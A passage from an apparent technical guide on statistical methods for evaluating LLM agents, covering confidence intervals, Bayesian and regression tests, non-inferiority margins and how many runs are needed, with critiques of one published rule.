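| 99% | 98.6% | 1.4% | 0.0% |

Wrong verdicts are rare, but the test is often inconclusive. An agent with a true pass rate of 90%, five points above the requirement, gets a pass verdict only 11% of the time, and even an agent at 95% gets one little more than half the time. The tester should therefore expect an inconclusive result from 50 runs when an agent is only moderately better than required, and such a result doesn't suggest a problem with the agent. Switching to a 90% interval lowers the cut-off for a pass to 47 and raises the 90% agent's chance of passing to 25%. Raising that chance much further requires more runs.

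Very small tests cannot produce a pass, even if every run succeeds. In that case, the lower Wilson limit is n/(n + z²), which first reaches 85% at 22 runs. The exact interval requires 23. A harness that runs each scenario ten times against an 85% requirement can therefore only report fail or inconclusive.

Some testers use a different rule for failing an agent. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), a report on a model that selects among options, requires the whole 95% interval to be on the safe side of the threshold for a pass, but counts a result as a fail if the observed value is on the wrong side. With 50 runs and a requirement of 85%, this rule would fail any agent with 42 or fewer successes. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 85% would then fail 48% of the time, and one at 90% would fail 12% of the time, slightly more often than it passes. That may be acceptable where a wrong pass is dangerous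 and a wrong fail only causes some extra work. But readers of the verdict need to know that a fail under this rule isn't strong evidence that the agent falls short.

### Does the error guarantee hold?

According to Bhardwaj's soundness theorem, an agent whose true pass rate is below the requirement passes the test with probability at most α. If such an agent passes, the whole confidence interval lies above its true pass rate, so the interval has missed that rate. A confidence interval at level 1 − α misses the true rate with probability at most α, so the probability of a wrong pass is also at most α.

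The last step doesn't hold for the Wilson interval, because its coverage is only approximately 1 − α. For example, with three runs and a required rate of 43%, three successes give a lower limit of 43.8%, so the agent passes. An agent with a true rate of 42.9% gets three successes 7.9% of the time, which exceeds the theorem's 5% bound.

At realistic required rates, the test rarely passes an agent that falls short. If the requirement is 85%, an agent just below it passes about 1.4% of the time with 50 runs, 2.8% with 22 and 2.5% with 200, all well below 5%. Wrong fails are a more serious problem, especially when the requirement is very high. Suppose a company requires 99% and runs the agent 17 times. One failure gives a 95% Wilson interval of 73.0% to 98.95%, which is entirely below 99%, so the agent fails the test. But an agent that meets the requirement with a true success rate of exactly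 99% has at least one failure in 17 runs 15.7% of the time. That is about six times the 2.5% error rate that a 95% interval should have on each side.

The full proof in the appendix of Bhardwaj's paper uses the Clopper-Pearson interval, which has guaranteed coverage. The proof is valid, but for a different rule from the one the paper defines. With the Clopper-Pearson interval, the guarantee is stronger than the theorem requires, because a wrong pass can happen only when the whole interval lies above the true pass rate, which has a probability of at most α/2.

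The exact and Wilson rules usually agree, but they disagree on Bhardwaj's own example. For 180 successes in 200 runs, the exact lower limit is 84.98%, just below the required 85%. The p-value for the null hypothesis that the pass rate is at most 85% is 0.0255, just above 0.025. The exact rule therefore returns an inconclusive verdict, while the Wilson rule used in the example returns a pass.

A tester who wants to state an error rate should use the exact rule, which makes only slightly more results inconclusive. With 50 runs and a required rate of 85%, the cut-off for a pass stays at 48, and the cut-off for a fail moves from 37 to 36. For the ticket-routing agent, with 450 tickets, a required rate of 90% and 5% allowed for each type of error, the agent passes under the exact rule with 416 or more correct tickets (92.4%) and fails with 393 or fewer (87.3%).

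According to the second part of the theorem, an agent that passes has a true rate of at least θ − ε with probability at least 1 − α, where ε shrinks as the number of runs grows. Bhardwaj's formula makes ε about 14 points for 50 runs, so for a requirement of 85% this would guarantee only 71%. Even that guarantee doesn't hold for the agents that pass, because if every agent a team tests has a true rate of 70%, every agent that passes does so by luck and falls short of 71%.

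Bhardwaj describes α both as a limit on wrong fails and as a limit on wrong passes. Both descriptions are correct under the exact rule, because it limits each error to α/2. Bhardwaj defines β as the limit on wrongly passing a bad agent, which is the error the theorem limits with α. But the rule uses only the runs, θ and α, so setting β to 1% or 50% gives the same verdict. The rule doesn't limit the chance that a good agent fails to pass, which was 89% for the 90% agent above and which only more runs can reduce.

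### A Bayesian version

The Bayesian approach computes the probability that the agent meets the requirement, given the data, instead of an interval. The agent passes if this probability is high enough and fails if it is low enough; otherwise the result is inconclusive. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, propose this rule for software that lands simulated aircraft, with "continue" testing as the third outcome. They point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same observed success rate. With a uniform prior and a required rate of 95%, the probability of meeting the requirement is 43% in the first case and over 99.99% in the second.

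With the same prior, the probability that the agent meets the 85% requirement is 80% after 45 successes in 50 runs, 91% after 90 in 100 and 97.6% after 180 in 200. If the tester passes an agent when this probability is at least 97.5% and fails it when it is at most 2.5%, the first two results are again inconclusive and the third is a narrow pass. With 50 runs, the agent passes with 48 or more successes and fails with 37 or fewer, the same cut-offs as under the Wilson rule.

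The verdicts match, but the 2.5% limit means something different under each rule. The exact rule passes an agent below the requirement at most 2.5% of the time, whichever agents the team tests. The Bayesian rule instead ensures that at most 2.5% of the agents that pass are below the requirement. This second guarantee is closer to what a release manager wants to know, but it holds only if the agents' pass rates follow the prior. The uniform prior, for example, implies that only 15% of agents meet an 85% requirement. The true share is probably higher for a team with mature agents and may be lower for a very hard scenario.

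A tester can use a more informative prior, and Bhardwaj mentions a history of 92% success as an example. Suppose the tester gives this history the weight of 50 runs with 46 successes. If the agent then succeeds in 45 of 50 new runs, the probability that it meets the 85% requirement is 97.0%, compared with 80% without the history. This is enough to pass the agent if the tester requires a probability of at least 95%.

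That is a gain if the history still applies. But if an update has lowered the agent's true rate to just under 85%, the old runs still count in its favour even though they describe a different agent. It needs only 45 successes to pass, and it gets them 22% of the time. A Bayesian rule with an informative prior therefore has no fixed limit on wrong passes. The tester should calculate how often the rule passes an agent just below θ, as with any other rule, and report that number with the verdict. For a release test meant to catch unexpected damage, the uniform prior is safer.

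The posterior can also show how many questions an agent answers reliably, which the score from a single run can't. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) describes an agent that got 17 of 27 web-search questions right in a single run of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. Based on pass rates estimated from repeated runs of each question, the most likely number of questions with a pass rate above 90% was only six.

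### Older meanings of "inconclusive"

Three-valued verdicts are much older than LLM agents, but the third value originally had nothing to do with sample size. In the 1980s and 1990s, telecommunications engineers used conformance tests to check whether a product followed a communication protocol. The international standard ISO 9646, also published as ITU's *X.290* (1995), provided the framework for these tests, and ETSI's *ETR 022* (1993) drew on it for a common vocabulary.

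*Conformance Testing* (1993), a set of reporting guidelines from the same period, uses an inconclusive verdict when a test did not achieve its purpose but had no defect itself, and pairs this verdict with manual analysis. For example, a test of how a product closes a connection can't achieve its purpose if the product has legitimately refused to open one. The later test language TTCN-3 kept the verdict as "inconc", alongside pass, fail and error.

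In this older sense, "inconclusive" describes a single run that never reached the point in question. The equivalent for an agent would be a refund scenario in which the payment service was down, which the ticket-routing specification treats as an unscored run. An engineer investigates such a result by reading the log. A statistically inconclusive verdict can come from 50 runs that all executed correctly, and reading their logs won't resolve it.

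The statistical meaning has a closer precedent in statistical model checking, which simulates a system many times to decide whether some behaviour is probable enough. Early methods could limit the chance of a wrong answer only when the true probability was some distance from the threshold. Håkan Younes's *Error Control for Probabilistic Model Checking* (2006) removed this restriction by allowing the method to report an undecided result. The paper also sets a separate limit, which Bhardwaj's rule lacks, on how often the result may be undecided when the true probability is well away from the threshold.

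## Testing whether a new version is worse than the old one

The other part of the ticket-routing claim is that the new version's pass rate is less than 5 percentage points below the old version's. Both rates are unknown and have to be estimated from runs that vary by chance, so the uncertainty is larger than when comparing one agent's pass rate with a fixed number.

Suppose the tester gives each version its own 50 tickets, drawn at random. The old version routes 46 correctly (92%) and the new one 40 (80%), an observed drop of 12 percentage points. Below, α is 5%, p-values are one-sided, and intervals have 90% confidence unless otherwise stated.

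### Two tests that disagree

The null hypothesis is that the new version is at least as good as the old one. Of the cases this hypothesis allows, equal pass rates fit the data best, so both of the usual tests start by assuming that the two rates are equal.

The pooled z-test estimates the shared pass rate from all 100 runs, which gives 86%. The standard error of the difference is then

√(0.86 × 0.14 × (1/50 + 1/50)) = 0.069

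The observed drop is 0.12/0.069 = 1.73 standard errors, and the normal curve gives a p-value of 0.042.

Fisher's exact test avoids the normal curve. It takes as given that 14 of the 100 runs failed and asks how often chance would put 10 or more of those failures among the new version's 50 runs. The probability of exactly x is

P(x) = C(50, x) · C(50, 14 − x) / C(100, 14)

Adding this up for x from 10 to 14 gives a p-value of 0.074. At α = 5%, the drop is significant under the z-test but not under Fisher's test.

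They disagree mainly because failures come in whole numbers. With 14 failures in total, Fisher's p-value is 0.074 if 10 of them belong to the new version and 0.020 if 11 do, with nothing in between. A 5% rule can therefore reject only from 11 upwards, which makes its real error rate 2.0%. *Elucidating the Foundations of Statistical Inference with 2 x 2 Tables* names this discreteness as the main reason why Fisher's test is conservative. The z-test replaces the steps with a smooth curve, so its error rate can land on either side of 5%. For two equally good versions with 50 runs each, the binomial formula gives these rates of wrongly finding a drop:

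| True pass rate of both versions | Pooled z-test | Fisher's exact test |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 95% | 6.0% | 1.1% |

The z-test thus exceeds its error limit for agents that nearly always succeed, while Fisher's test misses drops that it could have caught. A common compromise, the mid-p value, counts only half the probability of the observed result. Here it is 0.074 − 0.054/2 = 0.047. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) write in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* that the mid-p version of Fisher's test has excellent power and exceeds the error limit only rarely and slightly. Another option is an unconditional exact test, which fixes the number of runs per version but not the total number of failures. According to *Conditional and Unconditional Tests (and Sample Size) Based on Multiple Comparisons*, such tests tend to be less conservative and more powerful than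 Fisher's.

As with θ and α, the tester has to pick one of these before the first run. The difference between 0.042 and 0.074 is also small. If the new version had routed one more ticket correctly, the z-test would have given 0.069 instead of 0.042.

### An interval for the drop

A p-value doesn't indicate how large the drop might be. For that, the tester needs an interval for the difference. Newcombe's method builds one from the two Wilson intervals. If the old version has an observed rate p̂₁ with Wilson limits l₁ and u₁, the new version has p̂₂ with limits l₂ and u₂, and d = p̂₁ − p̂₂ is the observed drop, then

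lower = d − √((p̂₁ − l₁)² + (u₂ − p̂₂)²)

upper = d + √((u₁ − p̂₁)² + (p̂₂ − l₂)²)

The Wilson intervals are 83.3% to 96.4% for the old version and 69.3% to 87.7% for the new one. The interval for the drop is 0.4 to 23.6 points. At 95% confidence it is −1.9 to 25.9 points, where a negative drop is an improvement.

The interval for the drop excludes zero, even though the two Wilson intervals, at the same confidence level, overlap by more than four points. People often take such an overlap to mean that there is no real difference, but requiring the intervals not to overlap is too strict. It allows for both estimates being off by the full amount in opposite directions, which is unlikely. If each estimate has a standard error s, two 95% intervals separate only when the estimates are 3.92s apart, but the 95% interval for the difference already excludes zero at 2.77s. Requiring a gap is therefore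 equivalent to requiring a two-sided p-value below about 0.006. Arawjo lists reading overlapping error bars among common practices that don't answer the question, and *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) computes an interval for each difference for this reason.

### Running both versions on the same tickets

Two separate sets of tickets also differ in difficulty, and this adds noise to the comparison. Giving both versions the same tickets removes it. Suppose the totals are again 46 and 40, but from one set of 50 tickets:

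| | New version succeeds | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version succeeds | 39 | 7 |
| Old version fails | 1 | 3 |

McNemar's test uses only the eight discordant tickets, on which the versions had different outcomes, because the other 42 carry no information about which version is better. If the versions are equally good, each is equally likely to do better on any discordant ticket, so the probability that the new version does worse on seven or more of the eight is 9/256 = 0.035.

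This result depends on how many tickets the new version lost and gained, so the harness has to save each ticket's result under both versions, not just the two totals. The totals would still be 46 and 40 if the new version had lost six tickets and gained none, or lost ten and gained four, but the p-value would be 0.016 in the first case and 0.090 in the second.

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to check whether compressing a language model has made it less accurate. In a typical case, the model answers about half the questions correctly, and compression changes whether the answer is correct on about 10% of all questions. Treating the two scores as independent would overstate the standard error of their difference by a factor of about 2.2, enough to hide many real losses in accuracy.

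Their experiments also show that the number of changed outcomes is a poor sign of whether a model has become worse. Rerunning an unmodified Llama model on 25,282 questions changed 331 outcomes, with 163 losses and 168 gains. One compressed version had 1,095 losses and 1,106 gains. Another, which stored part of the model's working memory at lower precision, had 1,241 losses and 1,042 gains. The two compressed versions changed nearly the same number of outcomes, but only the second was clearly worse (p = 0.00002).

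Removing questions whose outcome is unlikely to change is risky when testing agents. Kübler and colleagues recommend it because such questions take compute to run but add no signal. However, a new prompt can break a task that the old version never failed, and a tester who has removed that task won't find out. In one test, compression changed 2,472 outcomes, and 356 of those were on questions where the original model had always succeeded or always failed.

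McNemar's test has the same problem with whole numbers as Fisher's. Fagerland and colleagues calculated the error rates of several versions of it in 9,595 settings with 10 to 100 pairs, using a two-sided 5% limit:

| Version of McNemar's test | Average error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Normal approximation | 4.3% | 5.4% |
| Mid-p | 3.5% | 4.95% |

They advise against the exact version and recommend mid-p. Arawjo also recommends mid-p for pass-or-fail data. For the 50 tickets, the mid-p value is 0.020. Mid-p is not proven to keep the false positive rate at or below α, so a tester who has promised a strict α still needs the exact version, but this evidence is good enough for most release tests.

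For the interval, Arawjo recommends a method by Bonett and Price. It adds one ticket to each kind of discordant outcome. If b tickets are lost and c gained out of n, then with p_b = (b + 1)/(n + 2) and p_c = (c + 1)/(n + 2), the interval for the drop is

p_b − p_c ± z · √((p_b + p_c − (p_b − p_c)²) / (n + 2))

For seven lost and one gained, this gives an interval of 1.9 to 21.2 points, slightly narrower than the unpaired one. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals for paired pass-or-fail data never reached their stated coverage, even with 100 items.

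The test assumes that the pairs are independent. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents respect access permissions, therefore gives each scenario its own user, tool and resource and starts every run in a fresh session. It also limits its conclusions to its own scenarios, because they are not a random sample of a larger population.

*REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* shows how fragile a significant result can be. Its agent, which hands simple choices to a small decision model, succeeded on 95 of 100 tasks, and the baseline succeeded on 88. The agent passed eight tasks that the baseline failed and failed one that the baseline passed, for a two-sided p-value of 0.039. In the rerun described earlier, the baseline rose to 91 while the agent stayed at 95, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1 to +9 points. Together, the two results support a gain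 smaller than seven points, though the second doesn't refute the first.

### Several runs per ticket

A permutation test assumes that if the two versions are equally good, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable on every ticket. The tester swaps the two versions' results on a random selection of tickets, recomputes the drop, and repeats many times. If m shuffles produce s drops at least as large as the observed one, the p-value is (s + 1)/(m + 1). With one run per ticket, this gives the same p-value as McNemar's exact test, apart from the randomness of the shuffles.

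Unlike McNemar's test, it still works when each ticket has several runs. Suppose each version runs ten times on each of eight tickets:

| Ticket | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version's successes | 10 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 72 |
| New version's successes | 7 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 60 |
| Drop | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 12 |

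The tester swaps all ten runs of a ticket together, which reverses the sign of its drop. Seven tickets have a non-zero drop, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible sign patterns. Four of them give a total of at least 12, so the p-value is 4/128 = 0.031. A z-test that treated the data as 80 independent runs per version would give 0.006.

The smaller number is wrong for a claim about all tickets, because ten runs on one ticket provide little information about other tickets. Kübler and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which every rerun gives the same result as the first. If the tester ran the earlier 50-ticket comparison five times and got the same results each time, the counts would be 35 lost and 5 gained. McNemar's test on those counts would give a p-value below one in a million, although the repeats added no information.

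Runs of real agents fall between this extreme and full independence. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, the correlation between runs on the same task was 0.48. With five runs per task, that correlation makes the correct interval for an average pass rate about 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the runs as independent. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* reports a typical factor of about 1.5 for its 15 tasks with five runs each.

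The usual procedure is therefore to average each version's runs on each task, take the difference, and treat the task as the unit of analysis. *ParanoiaEval* (2026), which measures unnecessary defensive work by coding agents, does this with 200 task pairs and three runs per condition. It computes p-values by swapping whole sets of runs between conditions, and intervals by resampling whole task pairs. More runs per task make each difference more precise but don't make up for having too few tasks. With four tickets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/16, however many runs each ticket gets.

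If the claim covers only the tickets in a fixed suite, the choice of tickets adds no uncertainty, so the tester can shuffle individual runs between the versions within each ticket. For the eight tickets above, this gives a p-value of about 0.01.

### Measuring the size of the drop

Bhardwaj proposes three measures of effect size. For the original example of 92% and 80%, they are:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
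|---|---|---|
| Absolute difference | p̂₁ − p̂₂ | 12 points |
| Cohen's h | 2 arcsin√p̂₁ − 2 arcsin√p̂₂ | 0.35 |
| Odds ratio | [p̂₁/(1 − p̂₁)] / [p̂₂/(1 − p̂₂)] | 2.9 |

Bhardwaj uses Cohen's h as the primary measure and calls values below 0.2 small, values from 0.2 to 0.5 medium and higher values large. The arcsine transformation in h makes its standard error nearly independent of the pass rate, which is convenient for planning. But the same h can correspond to very different losses. A drop from 99% to 92.5% adds 6.5 failures per 100 tickets and a drop from 50% to 33% adds 17, yet both have an h of 0.35.

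The odds are the number of successes per failure, 11.5 for the old version and 4 for the new one, so the odds ratio is 2.9. An odds ratio suits statistical models that combine tasks of different difficulty, but readers tend to misinterpret it. They may think the new version fails 2.9 times as often as the old one, when it fails 2.5 times as often. If the old version never fails, the odds ratio is infinite.

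The absolute difference is the best measure for a release decision because costs depend on it directly. In the ticket-routing example, each point lost costs $100 a day, so a drop of 12 points costs $1,200 a day, whatever the old version's score.

A small drop can be statistically significant while a large one is not. The compressed Llama model with the p-value of 0.00002 lost only 0.79 points of accuracy, far below the 5-point margin for ticket routing. Suppose instead that an old version succeeds in 18 of 20 runs and a new one in 14 of 20. The drop is 20 points, but Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.12 and even the z-test gives 0.057. Patra and Jha (2026), in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, warn that a p-value depends on both study size and effect size, and that "not significant" doesn't mean "no effect".

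### Showing that any drop is small enough

The tests so far check for evidence of a drop. Releasing a new version requires evidence that there is no serious drop, and failing to detect one isn't enough, because a test with few runs rarely detects anything. The null hypothesis of a non-inferiority test is that the new version is worse by δ or more, and the new version passes only if the test rejects this hypothesis. Equivalently, it passes when the whole interval for the drop lies below δ.

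Non-inferiority testing is standard in medicine. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of an antibiotic for children with pneumonia. The observed difference was 0.1 percentage points, with a 90% interval of −3.8 to 3.9. The whole interval was below the margin of 8 points, so the trial showed non-inferiority. Some studies are stricter, such as *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make bounded decisions. It requires a 95% interval to lie below the margin, which limits the chance of a wrong pass to 2.5%.

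For the ticket-routing test, the margin δ is 5 points and both versions run on the same 450 tickets. Suppose the old version routes 421 correctly and the new one routes 417, with 31 tickets that only the old version gets right and 27 that only the new one does. The interval for the drop is −1.9 to 3.7 points, which is entirely below the margin, so the new version passes. In the 50-run example, the new version doesn't pass because the interval is 0.4 to 23.6 points, and its upper end is far above the margin.

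An equivalence test requires the difference to lie within δ in both directions, so a new version that was much better than the old one would not pass. Partly for this reason, *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) uses a non-inferiority test rather than an equivalence test to assess whether a language model can replace a human annotator.

The whole confidence interval for the drop in success rate has to lie below the margin, not just the observed drop. *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* planned to accept its agent if the observed success rate was no more than 2 points below the baseline's. The agent met that rule with all three backup models. With Kimi K3, however, success fell from 100% to 98%, and the 95% interval included drops of up to 5 points. The appendix acknowledges that non-inferiority is not established in this case, but the introduction describes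 success as within the "non-inferiority margin" for all three models.

With another backup model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both agents succeeded on 86 tasks, and the bootstrap interval for the difference runs from 0 to 0. The bootstrap gives this interval whenever no task changes outcome, because it can only resample differences of zero. The appendix doesn't mention that this interval understates the uncertainty. If the new agent really lost 2.5% of tasks and gained none, 100 tasks would still show no change 8% of the time. A drop of more than 2 points therefore remains plausible, and the pass verdict is unreliable.

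Missing the margin doesn't prove that the new version is worse. *Stateful CARS* (2026) compared agents on 15 customer-service tasks with a margin of 10 points. Four of six variants missed the margin because their intervals were too wide. Two runs of the same configuration moved the average reward by 13 points in opposite directions. *Stateful CARS* calls the result unresolved and estimates that the comparison would take 10 to 100 times as many tasks. In *CoVeR* (2026), a study of agents that search for answers, one comparison missed a 1-point margin. That margin was smaller than the difference the test could reliably detect, so even an identical agent would be very unlikely to meet it.

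### Two meanings of "fail"

A tester could fail a new version when the runs show any drop at all, which means that the whole interval lies above zero. Or the tester could require evidence of a drop larger than δ, which means that the whole interval lies above δ. Both rules pass a version when the interval lies below δ, unless it fails. With δ at 5 points, the possible positions give these verdicts:

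| Interval for the drop, in points | What the runs show | Fail on any drop | Fail on a drop above δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 to −2 | The new version is better | Pass | Pass |
| −3 to 2 | Any drop is below 5 points | Pass | Pass |
| 1 to 4 | A real but tolerable drop | Fail | Pass |
| −2 to 8 | Neither a drop nor its absence | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| 0.4 to 23.6 | A drop of uncertain size | Fail | Inconclusive |
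| 7 to 19 | A drop above 5 points | Fail | Fail |

The two rules give different verdicts when a drop is real but tolerable. With enough runs, failing on any drop would reject a version that was only 0.1 points worse, which contradicts the decision to tolerate losses below δ. The ticket-routing specification therefore requires the other rule, under which each verdict is wrong at most about 5% of the time. A harness can still report that a drop is real when the interval lies above zero. This is useful because several releases that each lose a tolerable 3 points would add up to a serious loss.

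### A published regression rule and its defects

Bhardwaj combines a p-value with a minimum observed drop. The null hypothesis is that there is no drop, and the verdict is

- fail if the p-value is below α and the observed drop is at least δ
- pass if the p-value is α or more and the power is at least 1 − β
- inconclusive otherwise

Requiring both significance and a minimum size has a sensible aim, to keep trivial drops from failing a version. But the definition doesn't specify whether the p-value comes from Fisher's test or the z-test, and this choice can change the verdict. In the 50-run example, with δ at 10 points and β at 10%, the new version fails under the z-test, but the result is inconclusive under Fisher's test because 50 runs give less than 50% power to detect a 10-point drop.

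A more serious problem concerns the theorem about detecting regressions. It states that if the true drop is exactly δ and each version has at least

n = (z₁₋α + z₁₋β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

runs, the verdict is fail with probability at least 1 − β. Here p₁ and p₂ are the true pass rates, and the two z-values are 1.645 and 1.282 for α = 5% and β = 10%. For a drop from 92% to 82%, the formula gives 190 runs per version, which should detect the drop 90% of the time.

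But the rule can't return a fail when the observed drop is below δ, which happens about half the time if the true drop is exactly δ. More runs don't help, since they bring the observed drop closer to δ without making it more likely to exceed δ. The proof sketch shows only that the p-value falls below α with the required probability, and leaves out the condition that the observed drop must be at least δ. With 190 runs per version, the true drop would have to reach somewhere between 14 and 15 points for the rule to fail the new version 90% of the time.

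For a true drop between zero and δ, more runs make the rule worse. The p-value eventually falls below α, which rules out a pass, while the observed drop settles below δ, which rules out a fail. The verdict then stays inconclusive however long the test continues. This table compares the rule, using the z-test, with the interval rule that fails a version only for a drop above δ. The old version has a true pass rate of 92%, δ is 10 points and α is 5%:

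| Runs per version | Bhardwaj's rule fails a true drop of 10 points | Bhardwaj's rule is inconclusive for a true drop of 5 points | Interval rule passes a true drop of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 | 53% | 42% | 48% |
| 500 | 52% | 82% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 98% | 98% |

When a drop is tolerable, extra runs let the interval rule recognise it but stop Bhardwaj's rule from reaching a verdict. The interval rule doesn't reliably fail a drop of exactly δ either. It is inconclusive about 90% of the time, but it has no guarantee of doing better.

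The power condition for a pass gives some protection. If the tester calculates the power for a drop of δ before the test, with β set to 10%, a version that is worse by δ passes at most about 10% of the time. β therefore limits this error, whereas α limits it in the non-inferiority test. But the calculation depends on a guess about the old version's pass rate. Suppose the tester plans 190 runs for a drop from 92% to 82%, but the true rates are 80% and 70%. Results vary more at these rates, so the rule passes the worse version 27% of the time. An interval computed from the actual runs would be wider to account for this variation.

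The definition doesn't specify which drop the power refers to. Some testers insert the observed drop into the power formula after the test, but this is circular, because the result only restates the p-value. For a one-sided z-test with α at 5%, this observed power is approximately

Φ(z − 1.645)

where z is the observed drop in standard errors and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. In the 50-run example, z is 1.73 and the observed power is 53%. A p-value of exactly 0.05 always gives 50%, and larger p-values give less. A pass requires a p-value of at least 0.05 and a power of at least 90%, so with observed power no version could ever pass.

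The same paper contains a Bayesian rule that avoids these problems. It computes the probability that the true drop exceeds δ. The new version fails if that probability is above 1 − α and passes if it is below β; otherwise the result is inconclusive. With uniform priors and δ at 5 points, the probability in the 50-run example is about 83%, which is inconclusive. As runs accumulate, the rule will pass a version whose true drop is below δ and fail one whose true drop is above δ.

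## Choosing the number of runs

Many of the inconclusive verdicts so far came from tests with too few runs. A tester can estimate the number needed in advance from α, β and the pass rates the test should distinguish. The tests below are one-sided, with α = 5% and 90% power (β = 10%), unless otherwise stated.

### One agent against a required rate

Suppose the required pass rate θ is 90%, and the tester wants an agent whose true rate p is only 80% to fail the test. The agent fails if its observed rate is at or below the cut-off

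θ − z_α · √(θ(1 − θ)/n)

where z_α is 1.645. An agent that just meets the requirement falls below this line about 5% of the time. The observed rates of the 80% agent centre on p, with a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% of them to fall below the cut-off, it has to lie z_β = 1.282 of these standard errors above p. Setting the two expressions for the cut-off equal and solving for n gives

n = [z_α · √(θ(1 − θ)) + z_β · √(p(1 − p))]² / (θ − p)²

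The first term in the brackets limits wrong fail verdicts, and the second limits missed failures. Because the difference in the denominator is squared, halving it roughly quadruples the number of runs needed. For pass rates of 90% and 80%, n is 101.2, which rounds up to 102 runs.

If the two rates are swapped, so that the requirement is 80% and the tester wants an agent at 90% to pass, the formula gives 109 runs instead of 102. The normal approximation also slightly underestimates the number of runs needed. With the original rates and 102 runs, the exact test fails the 80% agent 89% of the time, and it takes about 110 runs to reach 90%.

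### Two versions

For two versions, the number of runs comes from the formula in Bhardwaj's theorem about detecting regressions, which adds the variances of the two observed rates:

n = (z_α + z_β)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For pass rates of 90% and 80%, this gives 214.1, which rounds up to 215 runs per version. The total of 430 runs is about four times the number needed for one agent, because both versions have to be run and the results of both vary by chance.

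For a non-inferiority test, the tester puts the margin δ in the formula's denominator and usually assumes that the versions are equally good. If both have a true rate of 93% and δ is 5 points, the formula gives 446, which is why the ticket-routing specification requires 450 tickets. Testing the 90% requirement, the other part of that claim, would take only 239 tickets for a version with a true rate of 95%.

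Running both versions on the same tickets can reduce the number of tickets needed. The term in square brackets then becomes the share of tickets on which the versions differ in outcome. If that share is 6%, 206 tickets are enough. Testers rarely know the share in advance, so planning for 450 is safer.

Bhardwaj works through the case of 90% against 80% and gives about 109 runs, but the formula cited for this number is

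n = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

which gives 189.1 at p = 90%. The paper presents it as the formula for one agent against a threshold. However, the factor of 2 belongs to a comparison of two versions, and the α/2 belongs to a two-sided test. It also uses the variance at 90% for both versions, although results vary more at 80%. A two-sided comparison with the correct variances takes 263 runs per version.

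A sample of 109 runs is still about right for the question in the example, which concerns one agent and a fixed requirement. But in a regression test with 109 runs per version, the one-sided test would detect the drop only about two-thirds of the time.

### What the runs cost

The table applies the two formulas to drops from 90%. The costs assume $5 per run, the low end of Bhardwaj's range of $5 to $15 for a complex agent.

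| Drop from 90% | Runs, one agent | Cost | Runs per version, two versions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 30 | $150 | 65 | $650 |
| 10 points | 102 | $510 | 215 | $2,150 |
| 5 points | 362 | $1,810 | 746 | $7,460 |
| 2 points | 2,070 | $10,350 | 4,188 | $41,880 |

These run counts are for a single claim. Testing each of 50 scenarios separately takes 50 times as many runs. Sequential tests need fewer runs on average because they can stop early.

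The price of a run varies so much that the tester should measure it in a few trial runs. Bhardwaj's experiments cost $227 for 7,605 runs, or about $0.03 each. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that the same job on the same model cost $0.08 per run with one coding agent and $1.86 with another, mostly because the provider served much more of the first agent's input from its prompt cache.

### The smallest difference a budget can detect

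If the budget fixes the number of runs, the tester can solve the same formula for the difference. With 50 runs per version, the smallest drop from 90% that the test detects with 90% power is 23 points. It is 15 points with 100 runs, 10 with 200 and 7 with 400. If a 5-point drop matters and the budget allows only 50 runs per version, the tester knows beforehand that the result will probably be inconclusive.

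This calculation can show that a plan is overoptimistic. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) plans an experiment equivalent to 400 to 550 independent pairs of runs, after allowing for repeated runs on the same tasks. The smallest difference it can detect is 8 to 10 points, at 80% power and a two-sided 5% level. An earlier draft gave 4 to 5 points, which the paper now says doesn't follow from its formula. Using its 5-point margin would require the equivalent of about 1,500 independent pairs, unless a pilot shows that pairing reduces the noise.

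The smallest detectable difference also helps readers interpret a finding of no difference. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) detected no differences within two groups of model configurations, but reports that the smallest score gaps its single-run design could reliably detect ranged from 0.115 to 0.266.

### Tests that cannot succeed

Some tests have so few observations that no outcome can be significant. In *CogArena*, Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents taking part in psychology experiments through a web browser showed behaviour patterns known from people. One test, on whether agents avoid intervening in moral dilemmas, had only four observations. If both choices are equally likely by chance, even avoiding intervention all four times gives a p-value of 1/16, or 0.0625. The researchers removed the test because it could never reach p < 0.05.

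Other tests can reach significance but are unlikely to. In the human data behind the same experiment, 68% of decisions favoured saving people who were obeying the law. Detecting a preference of that size with 80% power takes about 50 observations, and CogArena has six. The result would be significant only if all six decisions favoured those people, which happens 10% of the time for an agent with a 68% preference.

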